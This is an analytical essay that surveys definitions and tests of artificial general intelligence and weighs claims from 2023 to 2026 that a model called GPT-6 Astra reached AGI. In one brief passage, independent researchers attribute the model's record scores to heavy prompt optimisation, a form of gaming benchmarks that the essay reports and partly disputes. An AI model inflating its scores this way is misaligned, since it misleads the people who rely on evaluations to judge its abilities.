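"Highly autonomous" can describe both what a system is able to do and how much independence people give it, which Morris and colleagues separate. They describe six levels of autonomy, in which people use no AI at all or use it as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or fully independent agent. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but people may still prefer a lower one, for instance when they are teaching somebody to drive. People decide whether a system may work for a week without supervision, but a definition of AGI seems to need to address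 whether the system could do so without going wrong.

The plural "systems" matters because a thousand narrow programs, one for each occupation, might together satisfy the charter's definition. Nilsson had argued against automating work this way and wanted general-purpose systems that could learn any of the jobs. Without a requirement like his, the definition describes an automated economy, which need not contain any general intelligence.

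Morris and colleagues add that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and that measuring economic value seems to require deploying a system. A capable system might earn nothing because the law forbids its use. However, unlike many benchmarks, economic value is already measured and cared about by people outside AI research.

OpenAI has not made the wording more exact. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the company's mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, but does not define AGI.

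### Levels of performance

Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, wanted to define stages of progress toward AGI instead of a single threshold. They reviewed nine earlier conceptions of AGI and concluded that a definition should concern what a system can do, regardless of how it does it or whether it has been deployed. The definition should consider both breadth and performance, and use tasks that people value in real life. They left out physical tasks but included "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

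Leaving out physical tasks excludes the coffee test. Mitchell describes a similar change across the field. When it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, common definitions of AGI shifted to mental tasks, and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. This made the definitions easier to meet, though one can also see it as a sensible division between mind and body.

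Their grid has a column for narrow systems and another for general ones. The examples date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
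| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" fits many earlier definitions best, while OpenAI's threshold is closer to "Virtuoso AGI".

A general system's level is the performance it reaches on most tasks, so its rating depends on what share counts as "most". Suppose a system performs at the 99th percentile on six tasks out of ten and like an unskilled person on the other four. If "most" means more than half, it is a Virtuoso AGI. If "most" means 90%, it is an Emerging AGI, three levels lower. Morris and colleagues expect the right share to be very high but below 100%, but they decline to give a number and don't list the tasks. Without a number or a task list, the grid provides good terms for describing systems,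 but people can't use it to settle a dispute about a particular one.

The comparison with *skilled* adults also makes the levels much more demanding than they sound. If one adult in fifty can program, the median programmer is in the top 1% of all adults at programming. A Competent AGI would have to match the median programmer, the median tax lawyer, the median translator from Finnish and the median practitioner of most other skills, which no person can do.

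According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the grid in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) for treating generality as either present or absent. They proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are. This is an improvement, since few systems are wholly narrow or wholly general. But as with Goertzel's intellectual breadth, the result depends on how one divides the world into tasks.

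Google DeepMind has since suggested testing ten mental faculties, listed in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them.

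Burnell and colleagues propose giving a system private, independently checked tests of each faculty. A representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school would take the same tests, with the same instructions and tools. The result would be a profile showing what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty. They illustrate the profile only with invented systems, because good tests are still scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

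They write that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the people in the sample. It would match at least half of them on each faculty, but not the same people each time. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed the usual bell curve, one in eleven would be, so about ten people in eleven would fail a standard that sounds like "an average person." Another one in eleven would be below the median on all ten, and a system exactly at the median would match only those people on every faculty.

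### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". To make this testable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research on how scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and many narrow ones below those. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten broad abilities to machines and make each worth 10% of the total score, with 100% meaning AGI.

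| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

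The tests of memory storage include remembering the name of someone introduced to the system the day before and using a new balance sheet format that a user explained earlier in the week. GPT-5 scored zero on these tests, although it got full marks in mathematics.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this approach with fixing the list of abilities in advance, which prevents developers from choosing only those their model is good at. The paper also notes that the definition does not require a system to transfer its skills to new conditions and leaves open whether answering when prompted is enough.

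The total depends on the weights, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together made up half the total, GPT-5 would score 68%. There is no evidence that hearing and reasoning matter equally to general intelligence, though equal weights are a natural choice when nobody has better ones.

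A single total can also hide a missing ability, which Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate with a system that scores 90% overall but has no memory storage. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes using averages that penalise imbalance. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, while the harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of their reciprocals. Here each ability has a score out of 100:

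| System | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 on all ten abilities | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 on nine, 10 on memory storage | 91 | 79 | 53 |
| 100 on nine, 0 on memory storage | 90 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary average ranks the system with very little memory above the balanced one. The other averages reverse the order, but they are so strict that a single zero makes the overall score zero. Fourati therefore averages the scores from a family of averages, ranging from the harmonic to the ordinary one. This gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24, compared with 27 and 58 on the ordinary average (Fourati's 58 is one point higher than the published total).

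Under this compromise, GPT-5 has a geometric mean of 16 instead of 0 because Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. Making that number a thousand times smaller would halve the mean, even though GPT-5 itself would be unchanged. Fourati also points out that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, but percentages on two unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

Some missing abilities are also probably not bottlenecks. A deaf historian would score zero for auditory processing, which would make the geometric mean zero, even though the historian is no less generally intelligent. Henry Molaison, the patient with amnesia, would score little or nothing for memory storage. His loss was far more disabling than deafness, yet he still reasoned normally. Strict averages treat these cases alike, as does requiring 100% for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing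 the whole profile alongside the total, which seems wiser than looking for a better average.

Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind about workarounds. A model can make up for poor long-term memory by keeping a huge amount of text in its context, and for unreliable recall by searching the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" that create an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They concede that if the system has web access, a test of how well it remembers history would instead measure how well it searches.

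If only results matter, a workaround that always works is as good as the ability it replaces. Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably answer that keeping everything in the context window takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. But this is a reason to test systems on such tasks directly. If a system passed by relying on good notes, it would be hard to call its ability an illusion, since engineers rely on notebooks too.

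Hendrycks and colleagues have published a list of tasks that people grade by hand, so two graders can reach different totals for the same model. The project's website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone who applies their definition of AGI to a later model has to grade the tasks and defend the grades.

### Whether people are the right yardstick

All these definitions invite the objection that the human standard is arbitrary, most obviously because people differ in ability. The definitions refer to an unskilled person, the median skilled adult, a sample of people who finished school, a well-educated adult and an entire workforce, and the same machine can be above some of these and below others. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% on their definition represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not merely someone with a degree. Burnell and colleagues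 criticize earlier attempts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking solid comparisons with how people actually perform.

People also rarely work without tools. Morris and colleagues argue that the right comparison for a self-driving car may be a driver with modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. This makes sense for cars but becomes awkward when the tools include AI. Someone who can submit the machine's own answer never has to do worse than the machine, so a machine could hardly outperform people who use it well.

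These definitions mostly leave out cost. A system could reach 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' list, or the top level of DeepMind's grid, and still be too expensive for anyone to run. Hendrycks and colleagues have a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. They count speed as a tenth of the total, whereas Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks.

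A more basic objection is that human abilities are a peculiar mixture. Rohrer notes that rats sometimes outperform people at weighing risk and reward, so a machine improving on a benchmark of that skill might reach human level before rat level. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan, in the Scientific American article, argues that IQ tests reflect the values and conditions of their time. Many teenagers now learn calculus, which was out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, but they aren't necessarily more intelligent than their ancestors. An illiterate farmer of 1700 would lose most of the marks for reading, writing and mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' list, and Minai's octopus would do even worse. Machines also get no credit for abilities that people lack, such as perceiving the world by lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

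The usual defense of measuring machines against people is that there is no other model to use. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans "the only existing example of general intelligence". Wang and Minai would not accept "only", but people are the one example that nearly everyone who uses the term accepts. Humans prove that a single system can have this much breadth, and any definition that excluded them would be wrong.

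However, a single example of general intelligence can't show which of its features are necessary for generality, whether hearing, memory or a certain reaction time. Differences between people provide some evidence. Deaf people show that hearing isn't necessary, and Molaison's case suggests that lasting memory is less essential to reasoning than one might think. A list based on such evidence would probably include fewer than ten abilities, and would not weight them equally.

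The human standard is easier to defend when the question is about people. An employer who wants to know whether a machine can do an accountant's job has good reason to compare it with an accountant. But that comparison does little to show which of two machines is more intelligent if one is better at everything accountants do and the other is better at things no person has ever tried.

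## Whether AGI has arrived: the claims of 2023 to 2026 tested against the definitions

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had tested an early version of the model on mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology, and thought it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI because it did so many different things at close to a human level. They also listed what it lacked, including long-term memory, continual learning and planning.

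Later that year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford went further and claimed in an essay that AGI was already here. Their evidence was that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task. Predicting the next word of any text takes a lot of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks.

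People with brain damage can lose language and still play chess or do mathematics, which suggests that human generality does not depend on language. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly. He may be right, but his point supports only a weak sense of "general", close to Wang's idea of a system that can *try* any problem it can represent.

In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego argued in a comment in *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence. In their view, it is unfair to expect a machine to be perfect or an expert in everything, since nobody expects this of one person. This is a good reply to definitions that demand the skills of a whole workforce, but a weaker one to definitions that ask for ordinary abilities, such as remembering what somebody said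 yesterday.

### What the executives claimed

Well before GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that AGI already existed. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, reported the claim in March, along with research papers that disputed it. If AGI existed in March, Astra can't have brought it about in September. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, recalls that in 2024 Huang defined AGI as passing nearly every test designed for people, and thought AI might do so within five years. The later claims did not include a definition.

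According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Huang wrote his September post in reply to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data centre where OpenAI trained Astra. Nvidia had supplied the chips and invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang's financial interest does not make his claim that AGI has arrived false, but he gave readers no other basis for judging it.

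Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more careful. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said he thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. Because that claim covers three models, no test of Astra alone could refute it.

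Brockman's colleagues gave different answers within about ten days, as the Chinese business site Huxiu pointed out in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would be willing to call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company had come 80% of the way. Huxiu takes this disagreement as evidence that AGI has not arrived, since the argument should stop once a system has reached it. But people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

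### What the sceptics deny

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, responded on launch day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the model impressive but denied that its ARC-AGI-3 result proved AGI. He expected it to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Mike Knoop of ARC Prize also wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", The Next Web reported.

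Two early promoters of the term AGI also think that today's systems fall short. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better. People would not meet that standard either, so it fits superintelligence better than AGI. The complaint that today's systems learn from too much data is still fair, and Chollet shares it.

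Goertzel, who has been using Astra, finds that it only does faster what he could do himself. This is an odd reason to deny that a machine has human-level intelligence, since by most definitions a machine that could do everything a researcher can would have it. His other complaint, that Astra has no creative spark, is more relevant, but OpenAI's recent mathematical results are some evidence against it. On 1 August the company announced that an internal version of the model had solved ten open problems, and it published proofs that a computer can check.

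Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and an understanding of the physical world. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of rules and used them to plan many moves ahead. This is evidence that such a model can represent at least some worlds. But the games took place on small grids with fixed rules, and LeCun's objection is mainly about the physical world.

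In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to roll out GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and that independent researchers attributed GPT-6 Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. That criticism applies poorly to Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, because neither of the harnesses used gives the model advice about the games.

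OpenAI's own figures warrant more caution. According to The Next Web, a Fortune reporter compared archived copies of the launch post and found that five numbers had changed. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%.

### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society published its comparison on 10 September, a week after the launch, and found "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Its list of proposed tests includes the Turing, coffee, robot student and employment tests, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test, DeepMind's levels, and benchmarks for Atari games, robots, driving and scientific discovery.

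Some tests are less familiar. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from the machine's design. In the Piaget-MacGyver Room, engineers know in advance which objects the room will contain, but not which problem the machine will have to solve with them.

The society had direct evidence about Astra from ARC-AGI-3 and from OpenAI's own results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Astra's score |
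|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 41.4% |

The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing and Lovelace tests. It also noted that no one had directly evaluated Astra on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

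吴 concludes from such scores that Astra matches or beats people when the rules are clear and the answers are checkable, and often fails at long tasks with vague goals. The scores give some support for this, but percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable. A score of 41.4% on office workflows, for example, could be better or worse than a typical clerk's.

The society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form a computer could check. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but Astra deserves credit only for formalising it.

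### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Marcus also asked whether Astra could make progress on ten tasks from a bet he had made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, divide the tasks into three levels:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, laugh in the right places and summarise it without spoilers |
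| | Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text |
| | Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality, with no invented facts |
| | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
| | Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain description |
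| The most able people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books |
| | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays |
| | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries |
| | Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do eight of these tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. Ten entirely separate systems would not count, but developers may spend roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work adapting a system to each task. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks because they did not want the bet to depend on advances in hardware, and because Brundage had followed robotics less closely.

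They agree that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI, but eight is far too many to require. An ordinary adult who managed all four tasks at the first level would score four, and one who was also an expert lawyer and programmer would score six. Reaching eight takes at least two of the last four, so almost everyone alive would fail.

In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and then turned to tasks that look more like superintelligence. Forrester is right about the difficulty of the tasks, but its order of events is doubtful, since the bet dates from 2024 and Hendrycks and colleagues published their definition in 2025.

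On 3 September, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That count of zero now looks too low. For the task of formalising proofs, he and Brundage later settled on a test in which an AI must correctly formalise the proofs in all twenty of a set of papers, using theorems already in formal libraries. Astra's formalisation of the Navier–Stokes proof covers only one case, but a very hard one, so a current system would probably pass the test if somebody ran it.

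Two other tasks are arguable. Astra learns ARC-AGI-3's games faster than most people, but those games are turn-based and played on small grids, while the bet covers almost any video game. The Navier–Stokes proof may count as a Nobel-calibre discovery if the judges accept mathematics as science and find that people contributed little. The proof came from an unreleased model, which the bet allows because it concerns AI systems in general.

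The words "reliably" and "bug-free" make the programming task harder to satisfy than it looks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay from March 2026, reports results on 19 programming tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Newer models are stronger, though even good human teams seldom write 10,000 lines without a bug.

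On this evidence, AI has probably completed one of the ten tasks and perhaps three, well short of eight. The judges do not have to decide until after the end of 2027.

### The definitions applied to GPT-6 Astra

The table applies the definitions to GPT-6 Astra because the September claims were about that model. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores higher on ARC-AGI-3, but those scores would not change any verdict.

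| Definition or test | What one would need to know | Whether anyone knows it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Whether it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks | Yes | AGI, as were the models of 2023 |
| Goertzel and Pennachin's loose definition | Whether it has some self-understanding and self-control, and learns to solve new kinds of problems | Partly: it learns new games, but "self-understanding" has no agreed test | Arguably AGI |
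| Universal intelligence | Its expected reward in every computable environment | No, and nobody can compute it | None: the measure has no threshold |
| Pragmatic general intelligence and breadth | The weights of goals and environments, and its resource use in each | No | None until someone chooses the weights and a threshold |
| Wang | How well it adapts in real time with too little knowledge and time | Partly: it adapts within a task and through notes | Intelligent to some degree |
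| Bounded optimality | Whether another program would do better on the same machine | Almost certainly yes, since a better harness alone raised its score | Not optimal, but this does not measure generality |
| Orseau and Ring | A probability model of the universe | No | None |
| Bennett's artificial scientist | Whether it can set priorities and run experiments as generally as a human scientist | Only in part | Not shown |
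| Minai | Whether it copes with almost everything in its native environment | No: it is unclear what that environment is | None |
| Chollet's formula | How much relevant knowledge it had before each task | No: its training data are secret | None |
| ARC Prize's definition | Whether it can learn any human skill as efficiently as people do | For one family of games | Not shown |
| Capability and generality curves | Its success rate at each level of difficulty | No agreed scale of difficulty exists | None: the measure has no threshold |
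| Turing test | Whether judges take it for a person | For earlier GPT models | Probably passes short typed versions |
| Coffee and robot student tests | Whether it can do the task with a robot body | Astra comes without a body | Does not pass as released |
| Nilsson's test and OpenAI's charter | Whether it can do most paid jobs, or do them better than people | Partly, for computer work | No if physical jobs count fully, unproved for office work |
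| DeepMind's levels | Its percentile among skilled adults on most tasks | Partly: there is no fixed task list | At least Emerging, possibly Competent |
| DeepMind's ten faculties | How it compares with a representative sample of adults | No: good tests for some faculties are scarce | None yet |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Its score on ten abilities | The published scores stop at GPT-5, with 57% | Not AGI unless it gets full marks in all ten, including memory |
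| Marcus and Brundage | Whether it could do eight of the ten tasks | Partly | Not shown |

The most mathematical definitions help least in this dispute because they assign an amount of intelligence, and nobody has decided how much counts as AGI. Even if it were possible to calculate Astra's universal intelligence exactly, the result would not settle whether Astra is AGI.

### Disagreements about facts and about the word

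Nobody in this debate thinks that Astra alone can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. Whether that counts against calling it AGI depends on the definition. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) quotes Google's definition, which covers "most cognitive tasks", and a remark by Microsoft's AI chief that people often take AGI to mean matching humans at *all* tasks. Only the second definition requires making coffee, so this part of the dispute is about what "AGI" means. How well a model like Astra could control a robot is a separate, factual question.

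The dispute about continual learning is partly factual. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code in a maze game, Astra learned within the game, starting with a program for finding its way, then adding one for combat and another for predicting the guards' patrols. Huxiu objects that Astra discards its invented notation after each task, so its knowledge doesn't build up. Someone could test how much this matters by giving Astra a month of related work, letting it keep its notes, and checking whether it did better in the last week than in the first.

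But people who agreed about the result of that experiment might still disagree about whether it was learning. Brockman considers it a detail whether a system stores its memories in its weights or in a written scratchpad, as long as it adapts to its user. Someone who thinks real learning has to change the weights disagrees with him about what "learning" means, whereas the objection that notes can't hold a skill is a factual one.

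The most important factual question is how well AI handles long, unclear tasks. Huxiu reports that Astra can work independently on tasks for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Even 80% is low for most jobs. A project with five stages, each with an independent 80% chance of success, would succeed only about 33% of the time if nobody corrected the mistakes.

Huxiu also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran on its own. It fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. This is weak evidence about Astra, because Astra had been out for only a week when the article appeared and many human shopkeepers also lose money in their first four months. OpenAI's own demonstration is more favorable to Astra. When asked to build a website for someone changing careers, an earlier model worked for 13 minutes without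 asking a question, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into.

The "Economic Turing Test" of Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give better evidence than either anecdote. As Fletcher and Khan describe it, an AI agent does a job without revealing what it is, and passes if the employer then hires it. Mann would say that "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, had arrived once AI could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. An employer who watched an agent work for a month would see whether it remembered its instructions and noticed when a request made no sense. People could still argue about whether half was the right share.

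## Whether "general intelligence" names anything: arguments for dropping, relativising or keeping it

Several researchers reject the assumption behind the dispute over GPT-6 Astra, that some possible machine would count as AGI. Some argue that a system can be general only relative to a list of tasks. Others argue that even people are not general, so the term describes nothing.

### No learner is best at everything

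The mathematical case against generality starts from the no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose a commuter records whether the bus is late on three days. Two of the eight possible records begin "late, late", and the bus is late on the third day in one and on time in the other. If all eight records are equally likely, someone who has seen two late buses has a 50% chance of predicting the third day correctly, whichever way they guess. The same is true after any other start, so every prediction rule does equally well, including rules that ignore the first two days.

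*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) proved a similar result for agents that act and collect rewards. The environments are finite-state machines that never return to an earlier state, and all machines with the same number of states count equally. Every agent then earns the plain average of the possible rewards, so all agents are equally intelligent.

The ban on repeated states is essential. Suppose a machine has two levers, each of which always pays 0 or always pays 1, so there are four possible machines. An agent with one pull averages 0.5 points whichever lever it chooses. With two pulls, an agent that keeps a lever that paid and abandons one that didn't averages 1.25, while an agent that always pulls the left lever averages 1. Learning helps because the machine is in the same state for both pulls.

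Hibbard thinks the second law of thermodynamics prevents the real universe from ever repeating a state exactly. People can still learn, because new situations resemble old ones. He therefore concludes that a useful measure of intelligence must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. This is weaker than the claim that general intelligence is meaningless.

The stronger conclusion requires assuming that a general intelligence must beat other methods on average when all problems count equally. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows how strange that weighting is, since it makes a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) calls the assumption absurd for any real situation.

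Lattimore and Hutter prove that some method beats guessing if simpler problems get more weight. They call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny. A learner also needs good examples. In their illustration, the correct label for each of the sixteen binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 is its first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight labels, all of them 0, will probably decide that every label is 0 and get the other eight wrong. If coin tosses determine which labels it sees, it will very likely find the rule.

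Whether real problems are simple enough for this to matter is an empirical question. At most one in 2^99 of all strings of a given length can be shortened by 100 bits, so uniformly random data would almost never compress that much. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, compressed the labels of most of the real datasets they tried to well below their raw size. They also converted tables on subjects such as airline delays into images, and networks designed for photographs learned from these images to predict new cases. If one design works for both photographs and flight delays, the problems people care about probably share a good deal of structure.

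A stricter theorem does not depend on the uniform weighting. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) explains that every learner fails on some task at which another learner succeeds. For example, given any program that predicts the next bit in a stream, one can construct a stream that always does the opposite. The stream follows a computable rule, so a different program could predict it perfectly. No learner can therefore succeed at every task where success is possible. The theorem is a weaker objection to ordinary claims of generality, because everyday tasks rarely involve reversing one particular program's predictions, though an opponent with a copy of the program might do so.

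*Solomonoff induction* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that a preference for simplicity is itself an assumption about the world, which nobody can justify absolutely. It concludes that there is no universal prior and no universal learning method. That seems right, but it does little to weaken the case for keeping the term "general intelligence". The people and machines in this dispute all operate in the same world, and a learner that suits its regularities can be general there, just as a vehicle can be all-terrain without being able to drive on the sea bed.

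### The relativity theorems

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, builds this dependence into the definition. An agent is never simply AGI. It is AGI for a given family of tasks, with given probabilities of meeting each one, a given measure of performance and a given budget of resources. It must also satisfy nine axioms:

| Axiom | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| Breadth | Perform well enough on all but a small share of tasks |
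| Adaptivity | Become good enough at most tasks after limited practice |
| Transfer | Do better on new tasks after practising on others |
| Compositionality | Usually manage two tasks combined if it can do each alone, with moderately more resources |
| Robustness | Lose little on most tasks when someone changes them slightly |
| Autonomy | Perform well when given high-level goals |
| Tool use | Score higher on average with tools than without |
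| Calibration | Succeed about as often as its stated confidence implies |
| Constraint adherence | Seldom break the rules, and be competent while keeping them |

Two of these axioms exclude the best possible system. Performance runs from 0 to 1, so tools can't improve an agent that already scores 1 on every task. That agent fails the tool-use axiom and does not count as AGI. An agent that scored 1 without any practice would also fail the transfer axiom, because its score could not improve.

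Majumdar proves that an agent can be AGI under one set of task probabilities and not under another. The proof first assigns all the probability to a task the agent does well, then all of it to a task the agent does badly. But nobody would call a system general for doing one task well. The proof leaves open the practical question of whether an agent would often count as AGI under one broad list of human tasks but not under another.

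Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the probabilities can destroy an agent's AGI status. Suppose the breadth axiom requires success on 95% of tasks and an agent succeeds on 99%. If someone adds tasks that the agent always fails, it stays above the threshold until those tasks make up about 4% of the total. Only an agent exactly at the threshold can lose its status through an arbitrarily small change, and the same is true of a student exactly at the pass mark.

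The theorem on robustness contains an error. The axiom allows a slight change to do harm on some share of tasks, say 5%. Majumdar concludes that the axiom fails if a change does harm on any share of tasks, but this follows only if the allowed share is zero. If the allowed share is 5%, a change that does harm on 1% of tasks still satisfies the axiom.

Another mistake concerns transfer. Suppose an agent practises on n tasks and retains an amount of information I about those particular tasks. Its expected scores on the practice tasks and on tasks in general then differ by at most √(2I/n), which is 0.1 when n is 10,000 and I is 50. A smaller I lowers this limit, so the practice results are more trustworthy. Majumdar instead infers that when I is small, good practice results cannot show that an agent will do well on new tasks.

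Majumdar claims that no program can certify AGI, which would make it "ill-posed" for an AI to improve itself by checking its own generality. The claim relies on Rice's theorem, by which no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property. Rice's theorem covers programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's agents have fixed limits on time and memory. If the list of tasks is finite, an examiner could settle the question, however slowly, by running such an agent to the end of its budget on each task. Even where the theorem applies, an engineer may be able to prove something about a particular program. A self-improving system also needs only good evidence that its next version is better, not a certificate of AGI.

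Majumdar is right to demand that people state their tasks, probabilities, measure and budget, though Goertzel's 2010 formula already included most of these. But Majumdar goes too far in calling a claim "undefined" without them. "She is a good doctor" also depends on unstated tasks and standards, and people usually understand it from context. Context is not enough when speakers have different tasks in mind.

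### Whether people are general

Yann LeCun said on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argues that the term means human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence, the supposed model for AGI, is highly specialised.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) develops this into an argument that researchers should pursue a different goal, building specialists that adapt quickly. It argues that people are good at what mattered for their survival, and feel general only because they can't perceive their blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, seems good at chess compared with other people but is poor compared with a computer. In its view, definitions of AGI based on people are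 therefore inconsistent, because they treat human intelligence as general when it isn't. Definitions that cover every computable task are infeasible, because a finite system that divides its energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

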